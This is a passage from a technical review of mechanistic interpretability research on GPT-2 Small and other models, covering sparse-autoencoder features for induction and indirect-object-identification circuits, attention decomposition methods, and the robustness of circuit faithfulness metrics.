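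This explanation is an inference from the two sets of features, and it covers only one order of the names. When Mary comes first, the token after the first "John" is "went", and copying "went" doesn't reveal where "and" was. The induction heads would need to read information about "and" that earlier heads had written at the position of "went", or the duplicate-token heads could supply the information, since they read from the first "John" directly.

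### What this means for Pos

Makelov and colleagues computed the supervised dictionary's vectors for Pos from three prompt templates, one of which begins "Then, [name] and [name] were working at the [place]". In all three, "and" joins the names, so the first name always comes before it and the second after it. The average activation for one value of Pos therefore reflects both the order of the names and their relation to "and", and these prompts can't be used to separate the two. This is an inference from the templates, not a result the paper reports.

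Their checks on new data don't remove the ambiguity, because the held-out template also has "and" between the names, and moving the names to other token positions preserves their order and their relation to "and".

The successful edits of Pos remain valid on these prompts, but the ambiguity could cause problems with other sentences. In the sentence about Mary, John and Anna above, someone going by the order of the names would pick the vector for a repeated name in second place. But if the signal depends on "and", the activation would look more like one with the repeated name in first place, so the edit could have the wrong effect.

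The same ambiguity affects the labels of SAE features. Makelov and colleagues' list of possible meanings described position only as first or second name. On their prompts, a feature for "a repeated name that earlier came after 'and'" is active exactly when the IO name comes first, so it would get a perfect F1 score for "the IO name comes first". A larger sample from the same templates would not lower that score. A high F1 score can confirm that a label picks out the right prompts without establishing what the feature responds to.

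A task SAE could not have resolved this, because the two meanings always coincide in its training data. Kissane and colleagues trained their SAEs on web text, where "and" joins all kinds of words and repeated tokens occur with and without it. The texts that activated the features most strongly showed the role of "and". In Makelov and colleagues' tests, SAEs trained on general text gave much less control over IOI than task SAEs, but they have an advantage in finding out what a known signal means.

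Wang and colleagues could have made this discovery without an SAE in 2022. Their existing methods were enough to replace "and", and the experiment is easy to run. But they had no reason to try that word out of all the things that differ between the two orders, and the SAE features provided one. The features alone would have been weak evidence, because Kissane and colleagues examined them only briefly and one label contradicts its own examples. The patching experiments could have refuted the hypothesis, because replacing "and" should have done little harm if the features had been misread and only the order of the names mattered.

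## Induction features and the attention patterns behind them

In indirect object identification, the induction heads of GPT-2 Small direct later heads to a name. In ordinary induction they simply copy the token they attend to, so features in their output should represent the token that comes next. Kissane and colleagues found many such features and closely examined one from an SAE for the second-layer attention heads of GELU-2L, a small two-layer transformer.

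### The "board" feature

The feature appears to mean that "board" comes next by induction. It is active on a token that came directly before "board" earlier in the text. For example, if "blackboard" has already appeared, the feature is active on the next "black" and raises the logit of "board".

To test this interpretation on ordinary text, Kissane and colleagues wrote a simple rule, called a proxy, that marks every token with this property. The proxy marks nearly every token on which the feature is strongly active. At weak activations there are many false positives, tokens that activate the feature but that the proxy doesn't mark. Some of these were inexact repeats that the proxy missed. The size of the dictionary may explain others. It has about 16,000 features, while the model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the SAE may use a little of the "board" feature to reconstruct something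 that has no feature of its own. Kissane and colleagues point out that weak activations matter less for the model's predictions, and that genuine cases of "board" induction account for most of the feature's total activation.

The opposite error is a false negative, where the proxy marks a token but the feature is inactive. Kissane and colleagues found 68 of these in a million tokens and read every one. They judged that "board" was clearly a bad prediction in these cases, often because the text more strongly supported predicting another token by induction. In one example from program code, "on" is followed once by "Board" and then by "Challenge", "Offer" and several other words. The proxy checks only whether "board" has followed the current token before. An induction head divides its attention among all the earlier matches, so "board" may get only a small share. Most of the 68 cases therefore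 reflect a flaw in the proxy more than in the feature.

This defence relies on human judgement, though. A stricter test would compare the feature with the model's own probability for "board". It is also hard to judge whether 68 misses is a good result without knowing the total number of genuine cases.

Kissane and colleagues also tested two rival interpretations. If the feature stood for induction in general, it would be active throughout a repeated sequence of random tokens, but it is active there only when "board" is about to recur. If it stood for any confident prediction of "board", it would be active at the end of "In the classroom, the student ran her fingernails on a chalk". It is inactive there, but becomes active if the sentence mentions a chalkboard earlier.

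The feature's effect on the output also fits the interpretation. Multiplying its decoder vector by the layer's output matrix, and then by the matrix that produces the logits, gives its direct effect on every token's logit, which is highest for "board". Kissane and colleagues then removed the feature wherever it was active across 10 million tokens. Of the total increase in the model's loss, 82% came from places where "board" was the next token.

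### Tracing a feature to heads and tokens

An SAE for a whole layer doesn't assign its features to heads, so Kissane and colleagues developed two ways of finding out where a feature comes from. The simpler one uses only the decoder. If $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of feature $i$'s vector that belongs to head $k$, the head's share of the feature is

$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\|d_{i,k}\|_2}{\sum_j \|d_{i,j}\|_2}.$$

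Suppose a layer has three heads whose slices have lengths 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The first head's share is then 0.9/1.5 = 0.6. The shares are the same for every text, which makes them a quick way to sort thousands of features, but they can't show what happened in a particular text.

The other method, direct feature attribution, starts from the encoder. Before the ReLU, a feature's activation is a weighted sum of the entries of the $z$ vectors, so it splits exactly into one term for each head. Each $z$ vector is in turn a sum of value vectors weighted by attention, so each head's term splits into one term for each token it attends to. Leaving out constants,

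$$f_i = \sum_k w_{i,k} \cdot z_k = \sum_k \sum_j A_{k,j}\,\big(w_{i,k} \cdot v_{k,j}\big).$$

Here $w_{i,k}$ is the slice of the feature's encoder weights for head $k$, $A_{k,j}$ is head $k$'s attention to token $j$, and $v_{k,j}$ is the head's value vector at that token. The ReLU has no effect when the feature is active.

Suppose only one head matters, it gives "board" an attention weight of 0.8 and another token 0.2, and the encoder's dot products with their value vectors are 10 and 1, respectively. The activation is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, and "board" supplies 98% of it.

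For the real feature, head 1.6 explains 94% of the variance in the activation. Most of the variance also comes from earlier "board" tokens, and that share rises to over 99.9% for activations above 5. Independent work had already identified head 1.6 as an induction head, so the feature comes from the expected head copying the expected token. By contrast, another feature in the same layer, which is active in questions that start with "Which", gets more than 10% of its variance from each of three heads.

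### Hundreds of features for one copying rule

Kissane and colleagues then checked whether 586 other features in the same SAE, all with a decoder share of at least 0.6 for head 1.6, also behave like induction features. For each feature, they took the token whose logit it raises most and looked at 200 texts containing that token. An induction feature should be inactive just before the token's first appearance and active when the same pair of tokens starts again. Of the 586 features, 450 did this more than 60% of the time, compared with 3 of 500 features for which the head's share was below 0.1. Decoder shares are therefore a good guide to which features come from this head, although Kissane and colleagues call the search crude and expect errors in both directions.

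The known mechanism is one general copying rule with nothing specific to "board", so finding hundreds of features instead may look like a failure.

However, an SAE could hardly have found the rule as a single feature, because a feature is one direction and the head's output points in a different direction for each token it copies. The rule is in the head's value and output matrices, which turn any token into the corresponding output, while an SAE trained on the outputs can only list the results. The supervised dictionary for IOI is also a list, with a separate vector for each name that the name movers copy. The list and the rule describe the same behaviour, but the list is more convenient for finding out which token the model is about to copy. Even so, in the "both" task, which the model also solves by induction, exchanging as many as eight SAE features was not enough to match a supervised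 edit.

If each of the 450 features stands for one token, the list covers only about 1% of the vocabulary. For the rest, the SAE has to combine features for other tokens or leave part of the output in its error term. Someone who saw only these features might conclude that the head copies a few hundred common words, and would not predict that it also copies a rare surname. Wider dictionaries would help, but this family already takes up 5% of the working features in the SAE. Kissane and colleagues warn that SAEs for larger models may have to be extremely wide if many families have one feature per token.

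### A long-prefix head and a short-prefix head

GPT-2 Small has several induction heads, and it was unclear why a model would need more than one. Even an incomplete list of features revealed a difference between two of them, heads 5.1 and 5.5, which had seemed to do the same job. Kissane and colleagues ranked the layer 5 features by their decoder share for each head and inspected the top ten for each. Some of the features for head 5.1 were active only when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage. If the text contains A B C and later A B, such a feature predicts C. This suggested that head 5.1 specialises in long matches (long-prefix induction), while head 5.5 mostly requires only the current token to match (short-prefix induction).

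They then tested the idea without SAEs. Their main measure was the induction score, a head's average attention to the token that should come next by induction. They computed it on random tokens with matches of different lengths and on passages from the training data in which at least two tokens matched. In the training passages, they replaced the earlier matching token with a random one, so that only the last token still matched.

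| Measurement | Head 5.1 | Head 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Induction score on random tokens, one token matches | under 0.3 | about 0.7 |
| Induction score on random tokens, two or more match | over 0.7 | somewhat higher than with one |
| Induction score on real text after shortening the match | 0.05, down from 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Direct effect on the right token's logit as the match gets longer | rises sharply | roughly constant |
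| Most cases of clear attention in ordinary text | long matches | one-token matches |

The replacement test is especially convincing because nearly all of the passage stays the same, but head 5.1 almost stops attending to the predicted token. The result also fits the IOI circuit, which includes head 5.5 but not head 5.1. In the example about Mary and John, the first "John" follows "and" and the second follows a comma, so the matching prefix is only one token long. Kissane and colleagues contrast their finding with that of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, who earlier saw long-prefix matching in both induction heads they studied in a two-layer model. This difference between the heads in GPT-2 Small may therefore not be typical.

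### What the output cannot show

The evidence that head 5.1 needs a longer match comes only from people looking at the texts on which the features are active. The features don't show how the head detects the match, and direct feature attribution doesn't either, because it takes the attention weights as given. In the example above, it attributes an activation of 8.2 to an attention weight of 0.8 on "board" but doesn't explain why the weight is 0.8.

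A head computes its attention weights from its queries and keys, and neither can be recovered from $z$. One head might attend to "board" because it follows "black", and another because it is the most recent noun. If both gave it the same weight and had the same value vectors, their $z$ vectors would be identical, and so would the features of an SAE trained on them. Training a better SAE on the same activations wouldn't solve this problem.

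For induction, this leaves out half of the mechanism, the match between a query for the current token and a key that records the token before. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also trained SAEs on attention outputs in *Progress on Attention*, a preliminary update from Anthropic. They too found induction features, but concluded that such features don't help explain how attention patterns form.

### Features of queries and keys

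An obvious remedy is to train SAEs on the queries and keys themselves. *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads* reports a two-week project that did this for heads whose roles were already known. In the induction head of a two-layer model without MLP layers, the query features typically mean "I am X" and the key features "I follow X", which is the pairing the known mechanism requires. Here X is a common token or a group of related tokens.

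The project also tested one of these features by intervention, using the prompt "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", which the model should continue with "urs". The model gave "urs" a probability of 0.89 originally and 0.88 with reconstructed queries and keys. Removing the single key feature for "I follow D" reduced the probability to 0.008, while keeping only that feature still gave 0.78. In a sequence of repeated random tokens, subtracting the feature harmed induction on "D" much more than on the other tokens, so the feature also represents "I follow D" outside this sentence.

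These results also make it harder to use the number of active features to measure how concise a description is. The key SAE used 92 features at a time on average, but almost all of the effect on this prediction came from one. Only 215 of its features ever became active, far fewer than there are tokens, yet the head could still perform induction on random tokens. This is probably because many features respond to groups of tokens, and combinations of these features are specific enough to find the right match.

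The previous-token heads, which supply the information for the induction head's keys, gave a similar result. In the two-layer model, nearly every feature stands for one position in the text, so for example the query feature for position 40 has a large dot product with the key feature for position 39. In GPT-2 Small's head 4.11, each feature covers 10 to 20 positions, but together the features reproduce the head's attention to the previous token well.

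The method worked less well for the induction heads of GPT-2 Small. On the Dursley prompt, head 5.1's attention to "urs" fell from 0.63 to 0.13 when SAEs reconstructed its queries and keys. Many features in this model never became active, and a comparison of induction heads 5.1 and 5.7 showed no clear difference. That doesn't contradict the distinction between long and short prefixes, because the comparison didn't include head 5.5. The original 0.63 is a little surprising for a long-prefix head, since only "D" matches exactly. Perhaps "Mr" and "Mrs" are similar enough to count as a longer match.

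Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, worked on a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and split attention scores into products of query and key features, as Makelov and colleagues had done for IOI with supervised features and Kissane and colleagues with SAE features. If $f_i$ and $d_i$ are the strengths and directions of the features at the query position, and $g_j$ and $e_j$ those at the key position, a head's score is approximately

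$$\sum_{i,j} f_i\, g_j\; d_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, e_j,$$

plus terms for biases and SAE errors. They call each term a query-key attribution.

A large model has many heads, so Kamath and colleagues also had to find the relevant ones. They measured how much each head contributes to the connection between a feature $s$ at an earlier token and a feature $t$ at a later one, in the next layer:

$$a_s\, a_t\,\big(v_t^\top W_O W_V\, v_s\big)\, A_{t,s}.$$

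The two $a$'s are the features' strengths, the two $v$'s are their directions, and $A_{t,s}$ is the head's attention from the later token to the earlier one. SAEs at every layer keep this manageable because each connection can then pass through only one attention layer at a time.

Kamath and colleagues illustrate induction with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An earlier analysis with fixed attention had found only that the information came from the first "Sally". The query-key attributions suggest that the heads attend there partly because it is a name, and partly because it is the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the keys at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. This required removing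 the features in roughly 3 to 10% of all heads, apparently because other heads compensate. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads.

They also found the preceding step, in which a small set of heads moves information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", where it becomes a feature meaning that the previous token was "Aunt". These heads attend to "Aunt" mainly because features for first names match features for titles that come before names. The heads therefore act as previous-token heads here, but not only because of position, which the analysis ignores.

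Changing the name in the same prompt to "Aunt Mary Sue" separates exact matching from matching by meaning. The model now has to continue the second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". The query feature for "Mary" matches a key feature for the token after "Mary", as in the classic account. Separately, features for the name of an aunt or uncle match each other. The two kinds of feature interact little. A single pair of query and key directions couldn't produce this pattern, because "Mary" would then also interact with the aunt features.

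Kamath and colleagues chose the heads by their contributions on these prompts and do not report checking them against an independent list of induction heads. So it is unclear whether the heads that attend to aunts would also copy random tokens, which is how Olsson and colleagues define induction heads. The intervention is good evidence that matching by meaning matters for "Sally", but weaker evidence about induction in general. The method also explains a head's attention score for only one token at a time, while the final attention depends on that score relative to all the others.

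### Sparse replacements for attention layers

Researchers can also train a new module that imitates the attention layer but has simpler parts, instead of analysing the existing heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream at all positions. Each feature has an encoder that reads from the source token, a decoder that writes to the destination token, and a weighted mixture of the original heads' attention patterns that moves information between them.

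A dictionary of 100,000 features for an 18-layer model contained clear induction features that relied mainly on the known induction heads. Many of these features had almost identical mixtures of heads, as expected if a single copying rule moved many different tokens, because each feature can move only one direction.

Grouping the features by their mixtures gave group sizes that followed a smooth power law, with no gap between small and large. If models had some narrow rules for particular tokens and some broad copying rules, there should have been a gap, with many small groups and a few large ones. Jermyn and colleagues suggest that copying may range continuously from narrow to broad, which would make the contrast between one general rule and hundreds of specific features too simple. They ask readers to treat all these results as preliminary, like experiments a colleague mentions at a lab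 meeting.

The transcoders use the original attention patterns, so they can't explain them either. To explain the patterns, Jermyn and colleagues tried a method they call QK diagonalization, which learns paired features for queries and keys and lets each query feature interact only with its partner. A pair might be "the current token is X" and "the previous token was X". In almost every version, about 1,000 induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Many were more complex than simple token matching, such as induction on surnames or on syllables in words that start with C or K. But the reconstructed attention patterns were not accurate with a reasonable number of features, and adding more did not help. Jermyn and colleagues suspect that pairs of single directions are too simple to model attention, which agrees with the two separate matches in the "Aunt Mary Sue" example.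 They say how the transcoders relate to known induction heads, but don't do this for the QK features.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replaced the whole layer with one that computes its own attention. Their module, called Lorsa, has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction. A small head's activation at position $i$ is

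$$z_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j),$$

and only the heads with the largest activations contribute to the output. For each layer of Pythia-160M, a 12-layer model with 12 heads per layer, Lorsa had about 6,000 heads, of which 64 were active at a time.

One of these heads performs induction only for the word "you". He and colleagues removed SAE features from the layer's input and found that the head's queries depend on the current token, while its keys depend on features for "you" and for the token before it, such as "thank" or "with". Lorsa thus recovers both the matching and the copying in token-specific induction, while output features leave out the matching.

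He et al. also compared the "you" head with the original model's heads and found it divided almost equally between heads 5.0 and 5.7. They measured every original head's contribution to induction by path patching. Both heads contribute, but 5.0 scored 4.00 and 5.7 only 0.62. Other Lorsa heads perform induction for last names, for abbreviations or in Italian text. About half of all Lorsa heads come mainly from a single original head, and the rest combine two or more.

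Lorsa's heads share query and key weights in groups of 64, so they are less independent than they appear. Each group closely resembles one ordinary head, with a common rule for where to attend and a separate direction for each thing it might copy. He et al. had wanted simpler matching rules, but performance fell sharply when queries and keys had fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They suggest that induction may need many dimensions because the head has to match many possible previous tokens. The shared weights did not simply reproduce the original ones. Lorsa left about 11.3% of the variance unexplained when it learned its own query and key weights, compared with 12.4% when He et al. fixed them to the original values.

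This work has not yet recovered the link between the two heads of the induction circuit. He and colleagues looked for Lorsa heads whose output feeds into the queries or keys of later Lorsa heads, as a previous-token head feeds an induction head, but their early attempts failed. Elhage and colleagues had read that connection directly from the weights of a two-layer model. The "Aunt Sally" analysis comes closest to showing it between features, but only for a single prompt.

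## Recovering the list of circuit heads, and how reliable the list is

Makelov and colleagues started from heads with known roles and asked what their features represent. O'Neill and Bui (2024) went the other way in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*. They used an SAE's features to predict which heads belong to a circuit and compared the predictions with published circuits.

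### From head outputs to a list of heads

The method needs prompts that require the circuit and similar prompts that don't. For IOI, the contrasting prompts put a third name in place of the repeated one, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Anna gave a book to", which has no right answer. O'Neill and Bui made 250 prompts of each kind for every task and took four steps:

1. They ran the model on the prompts and recorded every head's output, averaged over the token positions.
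2. They trained one SAE on the outputs of all the heads for only ten prompts, which makes 1,440 vectors in GPT-2 Small. It had 200 features for vectors with 768 entries, so it had to compress them.
3. For each head and prompt, they kept only the number of the most active feature, called a code.
4. They scored each head by how many of its codes occur only on prompts that require the circuit.

If $P_h$ is the set of codes that head $h$ produces on the prompts that require the circuit, and $N_h$ the set on the contrasting prompts, the normalised score is

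$$u_h = \frac{|P_h \setminus N_h|}{|P_h \cup N_h|}.$$

Suppose a head produces codes 4, 9 and 17 on IOI prompts, and 4 and 30 on contrasting ones. Two of its four codes occur only on IOI prompts, so it scores 0.5. A head that always produced code 9 on IOI prompts and code 30 on the others would also score 0.5, although it separates the two sets perfectly. The score is therefore a rough measure of how well a head's codes distinguish the two sets of prompts. O'Neill and Bui then apply a softmax across all the heads' scores and predict that the heads above a threshold form the circuit. To predict connections between heads, they instead count pairs of codes that two heads produce together only on prompts that require the circuit.

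### Agreement with the published circuits

O'Neill and Bui measure agreement with the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen circuit head scores higher than a randomly chosen head outside the circuit. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compare their method with three others. ACDC removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the output enough. Subnetwork probing learns which components to keep by gradient descent, and head importance scoring uses gradients to estimate how much each head matters.

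The tasks were IOI, greater-than, and docstring completion, in which a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function. The SAE method had the largest area on all three tasks, except in the comparison based on connections, where ACDC did better on docstrings. On IOI, the SAE method took seconds, compared with hours for ACDC. It also found the negative name movers 10.7 and 11.10, which ACDC had found only with settings that included many irrelevant heads.

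| | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Heads in the published circuit | 26 | 9 |
| Heads in the predicted circuit | 40 | 29 |
| Performance of the full model | 3.55 | 77.0% |
| Performance of the published circuit | 4.11 | 71.3% |
| Performance of the predicted circuit | 3.62 | 76.5% |

(Performance is the logit difference for IOI. For greater-than, it is the probability of later years minus that of the other years.)

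The predicted circuits are much larger than the published ones, with 40 heads rather than 26 for IOI and 29 rather than 9 for greater-than. Their precision is therefore at most 65% for IOI and 31% for greater-than. The area under the ROC curve can still be large because most heads are outside the circuit. For IOI, 14 wrong heads are only 12% of the 118 outside it. O'Neill and Bui also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 score against the published list, which a researcher studying an unknown circuit could not do.

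Good agreement is evidence that the codes register a difference in the right heads' outputs between the two sets of prompts. It is only weak evidence that the features separate IO, S and Pos, because the method keeps just one code per head and prompt. In an exploratory analysis of greater-than, O'Neill and Bui found that the SAE's activations separated the centuries almost perfectly but ordered the years within them much less clearly, even though the answer depends on the year. The codes also can't reveal a head that does the same necessary work on both sets of prompts, such as recognising names. Agreement dropped considerably when the contrasting prompts were unrelated to greater-than.

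Much of the information is available without an SAE. O'Neill and Bui also ranked heads by how much their average outputs differed between the two sets. This worked less well than the SAE with ten prompts, but it reached an area under the curve of 0.80 to 0.85 on IOI and greater-than with about 500. More prompts made it worse on docstrings. The SAE seems to help, but a head's place in the ranking is weak evidence about the quality of its features.

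Some disagreements may be errors in the published circuit. For example, the predicted docstring circuit leaves out heads 0.2 and 0.4, which earlier work with ACDC also concluded were irrelevant.

### The same circuit under different tests

Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. In O'Neill and Bui's test, the same heads produce a logit difference of 4.11, which is 116% of the full model's 3.55. Wang and colleagues replaced the other heads' outputs with averages over three-name prompts, while O'Neill and Bui took the replacements from prompts with the repeated name swapped.

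Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) studied such choices systematically in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. Faithfulness here means the percentage of the full model's logit difference that the circuit recovers. They compared seven earlier circuit studies and found that no two used the same procedure. For IOI, they changed one choice at a time.

| Change in the test | Effect on IOI faithfulness |
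|---|---|
| Ablate connections outside the circuit instead of whole heads | much higher |
| Use activations from another prompt instead of an average | lower |
| Ablate at every token position | lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | higher |
| Test only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | higher than with the IO name first |
| Compute a percentage for each prompt, then average | much higher |

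Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as connections between heads at particular token positions, so ablating connections at those positions is the test that best matches their claim. The median score on this test is well above 100%.

The last row of the table comes from arithmetic alone. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. The circuit's total is 4, which is 89% of the model's 4.5, but the percentages for the two prompts are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found a few percentages in the tens of thousands and a wide spread among the rest. So although the circuit's average logit difference is close to the model's, on many prompts its logit difference is much larger or smaller.

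Miller and colleagues also examined Tracr models, small transformers whose weights are compiled from a program, so the algorithm is known exactly. One model computes the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. The connection appears necessary under zero ablation, which destroys this information, but irrelevant when its activation is replaced with one from another input, which leaves the information intact. When they used the same ablation to define the true circuit and to search for it, all three search methods they tried recovered it perfectly.

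Even when the program is known, the correct list of connections depends on how the task is defined. For IOI, zero ablation tests for everything needed to output a name, while mean ablation tests only for what is needed to choose between the names. A dictionary that lacks a feature for "a name comes next" could fail the zero-ablation test but pass the mean-ablation test. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same MLP neurons.

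### Prompts that should break the circuit

If the circuit only rejects the repeated name, it should fail when both names appear twice, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary was happy. John gave a book to". Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested such prompts (DoubleIO) and others that mention the IO name three times (TripleIO) in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024).

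| Logit difference | Ordinary IOI | DoubleIO | TripleIO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3.48 | 2.12 | 1.23 |
| Original circuit | 3.12 | 2.72 | 3.17 |
| Circuit with added connections | – | 1.62 | 0.97 |

The full model does worse on the altered prompts but still usually prefers the right name. The original circuit does better, with 129% of the model's logit difference on DoubleIO and 259% on TripleIO.

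Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation. In the original circuit, only the second "John" has a path through the duplicate-token and induction heads to the final token. The test removes the corresponding path from the second "Mary", so the ablated model can't detect that "Mary" is repeated too. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the ablated model, it attends more than twice as much to "John", which suppresses "John", the wrong answer. The good score is therefore a by-product of the test and doesn't explain how the model solves these prompts.

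A search for new circuits with Wang and colleagues' method turned up the same 26 heads. Adding 10 connections for DoubleIO and 20 for TripleIO to the original 110 brought the circuits to a little under 80% of the model's logit difference. So the list of heads holds up well on these prompts, but the list of connections was incomplete. It is less clear how the model chooses between two repeated names. It does better when the IO name comes first, perhaps because previous-token head 2.2 mostly attends to whichever name came first.

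Makelov and colleagues' dictionary tests leave the rest of the model running, so this error doesn't affect them. But the three variables don't include whether the IO name is also repeated. On DoubleIO prompts, an SAE feature for a repeated "Mary" in the output of head 8.6 could be correct even though the usual description doesn't include it.

### Backup heads

Backup heads can mask the effect of an ablation, as they did with the name movers. Suppose the name movers contribute 3.0 to a logit difference of 3.3, and other heads contribute an extra 2.8 when the name movers are ablated. The ablation then lowers the logit difference by only 0.2. Removing the feature for "Mary" from the name movers' outputs might have an equally small effect, even if that feature accounts for their whole contribution. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates such compensation to the "hydra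 effect", in which ablating an important head or layer causes another component to take over its function.

Freezing the other heads at their ordinary outputs avoids the problem, and in the example the logit difference would fall by the full 3.0. Ablation with freezing measures what the component contributes in the intact model, whereas ablation without freezing measures whether the model can perform the task without it. Makelov and colleagues' joint intervention on the name movers and their backups prevents compensation only within that group.

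### Whether a behaviour determines one circuit

In networks small enough for researchers to check every candidate, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found several circuits that each reproduce the behaviour without error, and several valid interpretations of a single circuit. Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits for the same task in GPT-2. They found a set of connections that performs IOI when everything else is set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing those connections. Two of the sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, share 96, or 4.1% of their union. With either set, the model scores the right name above the wrong one on all prompts.

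Chen and colleagues conclude that several mechanisms for the task are active at once in normal operation. Their results support this less strongly than they support the claim that many sets of connections suffice under zero ablation, because a set could work in isolation in a way that the intact model never uses. Their smallest set, which is right on 86.7% of prompts, may be an example. It has three connections: from the input to the first MLP layer, from that layer to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover, which lowers the logits of names it attends to. Its queries and keys receive no information, so it should attend equally to every token, read "John" twice but "Mary" once, and therefore lower "John" more. This explanation is inferred from the connections. If it is right, the set solves IOI by counting names, without the S-inhibition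 heads.

A stricter criterion also makes the circuits more alike. Chen and colleagues used a different search method and found that the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6% when they rewarded only the right choice of name, and by 34% when the circuits had to match the model's full set of predictions.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran automatic searches for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, of which 7,561 produced a circuit. The median pair of circuits shares 4% of its connections. About 48% of the circuits place the behaviour mainly in early layers and 44% mainly in late ones. Some of this disagreement comes from differences in size, since a circuit with 10 connections can overlap with one of 1,000 by at most 1%. But among circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still place the behaviour mainly in different layers.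 The circuits are also barely more similar in function than chance would predict, although at equal size they are more consistent than random ones.

The evidence is more favourable for copying. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model sees A B C D and later A B C, and has to predict D. They used tokens with different frequencies in the training data. The circuits had different connections but worked on each other's tokens, and in all but the smallest model a shared core recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. So different lists can describe the same computation. This doesn't contradict Mahale, who studied a different task and varied the search method and the ablation as well as the prompts.

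Most of this instability concerns connections found by automatic search. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that replacing the examples with equivalent ones can change the discovered circuit substantially. Circuits made of whole components are more stable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that they are consistent within a task but overlap so heavily between tasks that removing one damages other tasks as much as its own. A head's place on the list is therefore weak evidence that IOI is its main function, and features at that head that are unrelated to IOI aren't necessarily mistakes.

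The dictionary tests rely less on the exact list of heads than on claims such as "the S-inhibition heads carry S and Pos". Wang and colleagues' patching experiments and the supervised edits support those claims, and the low overlap between automatically discovered circuits doesn't refute them. But the low overlap does make a published list a poor standard for judging a method like O'Neill and Bui's, which is scored on every head, including those whose place in the circuit is borderline.

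### Models with a circuit built in

Researchers would have a more reliable standard if they chose a model's circuit in advance. Tracr models are built this way, but most of their weights are zero and they don't use superposition. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore built *InterpBench*, a set of 86 transformers that are more realistic and trained to implement known circuits.

Each step of the chosen algorithm is first assigned to a component of the model. Training then rewards the model when swapping that component's activation between two inputs has the effect the algorithm predicts. It also penalises any change in the output when activations outside the circuit are swapped. Without this penalty, swapping the assigned components' activations can have the predicted effects while other components still affect the output.

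One of the models performs a simplified IOI task using duplicate-token, S-inhibition and name-mover steps. It has six layers of four heads, and each step corresponds to a whole layer. The model can be used to test whether a dictionary finds the right variable in the right layer, but not whether its features match the roles of individual heads, because no division of labour between heads is known.

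Gupta and colleagues suggest that researchers could test SAEs on models like these, since the SAE features should recover the values of the steps in the circuit. They did not make that comparison because each of their models performs only one task and so has too few features to show superposition. O'Neill and Bui devote an appendix to compiled Tracr models, but their main comparisons use circuits in ordinarily trained models. A more demanding test would train one model on many known circuits at once, so that its heads had to store more variables than they have dimensions. The training would determine what each variable does but not which vectors represent it, so researchers would still need to compare dictionaries by their effects.

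### Assigning the fault

When a dictionary and a circuit disagree, some observations help to locate the error.

| Observation | Most likely at fault |
|---|---|
| Supervised vectors pass a test where an SAE with as many active features fails | the dictionary |
| Both fail, or the verdict changes with the ablation baseline | the test |
| Removing a feature matters only when the backup heads are frozen | the test |
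| The model can still do the task with what the supervised reconstruction leaves out | the list of variables |
| Changed prompts contradict a head's accepted role, with no SAE involved | the description of the circuit |

The S names missing from the queries of head 10.0 belong in the first row, because the supervised dictionary finds those names and they affect the output. The role of "and" in the position signal belongs in the last row, because replacing the word changed the model's behaviour, and that test did not use an SAE. Sometimes nothing is at fault. For example, the S features in the duplicate-token heads of layer 0 describe information that later heads barely use.

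Simple experiments that have not been run could explain other mismatches. The predicted IOI circuit of O'Neill and Bui includes at least 14 heads that Wang and colleagues left out. Path patching those heads with the backup heads frozen would show whether they affect the answer or only carry information that differs between the prompts. If they affect the answer, the published list is incomplete. Restoring the real outputs of heads 10.7 and 11.10 while keeping the other reconstructions would test Kissane and colleagues' guess about why their SAEs for the last layers raise the logit difference. If the rise disappeared in layers 10 and 11, the mismatch there would come from the dictionary.
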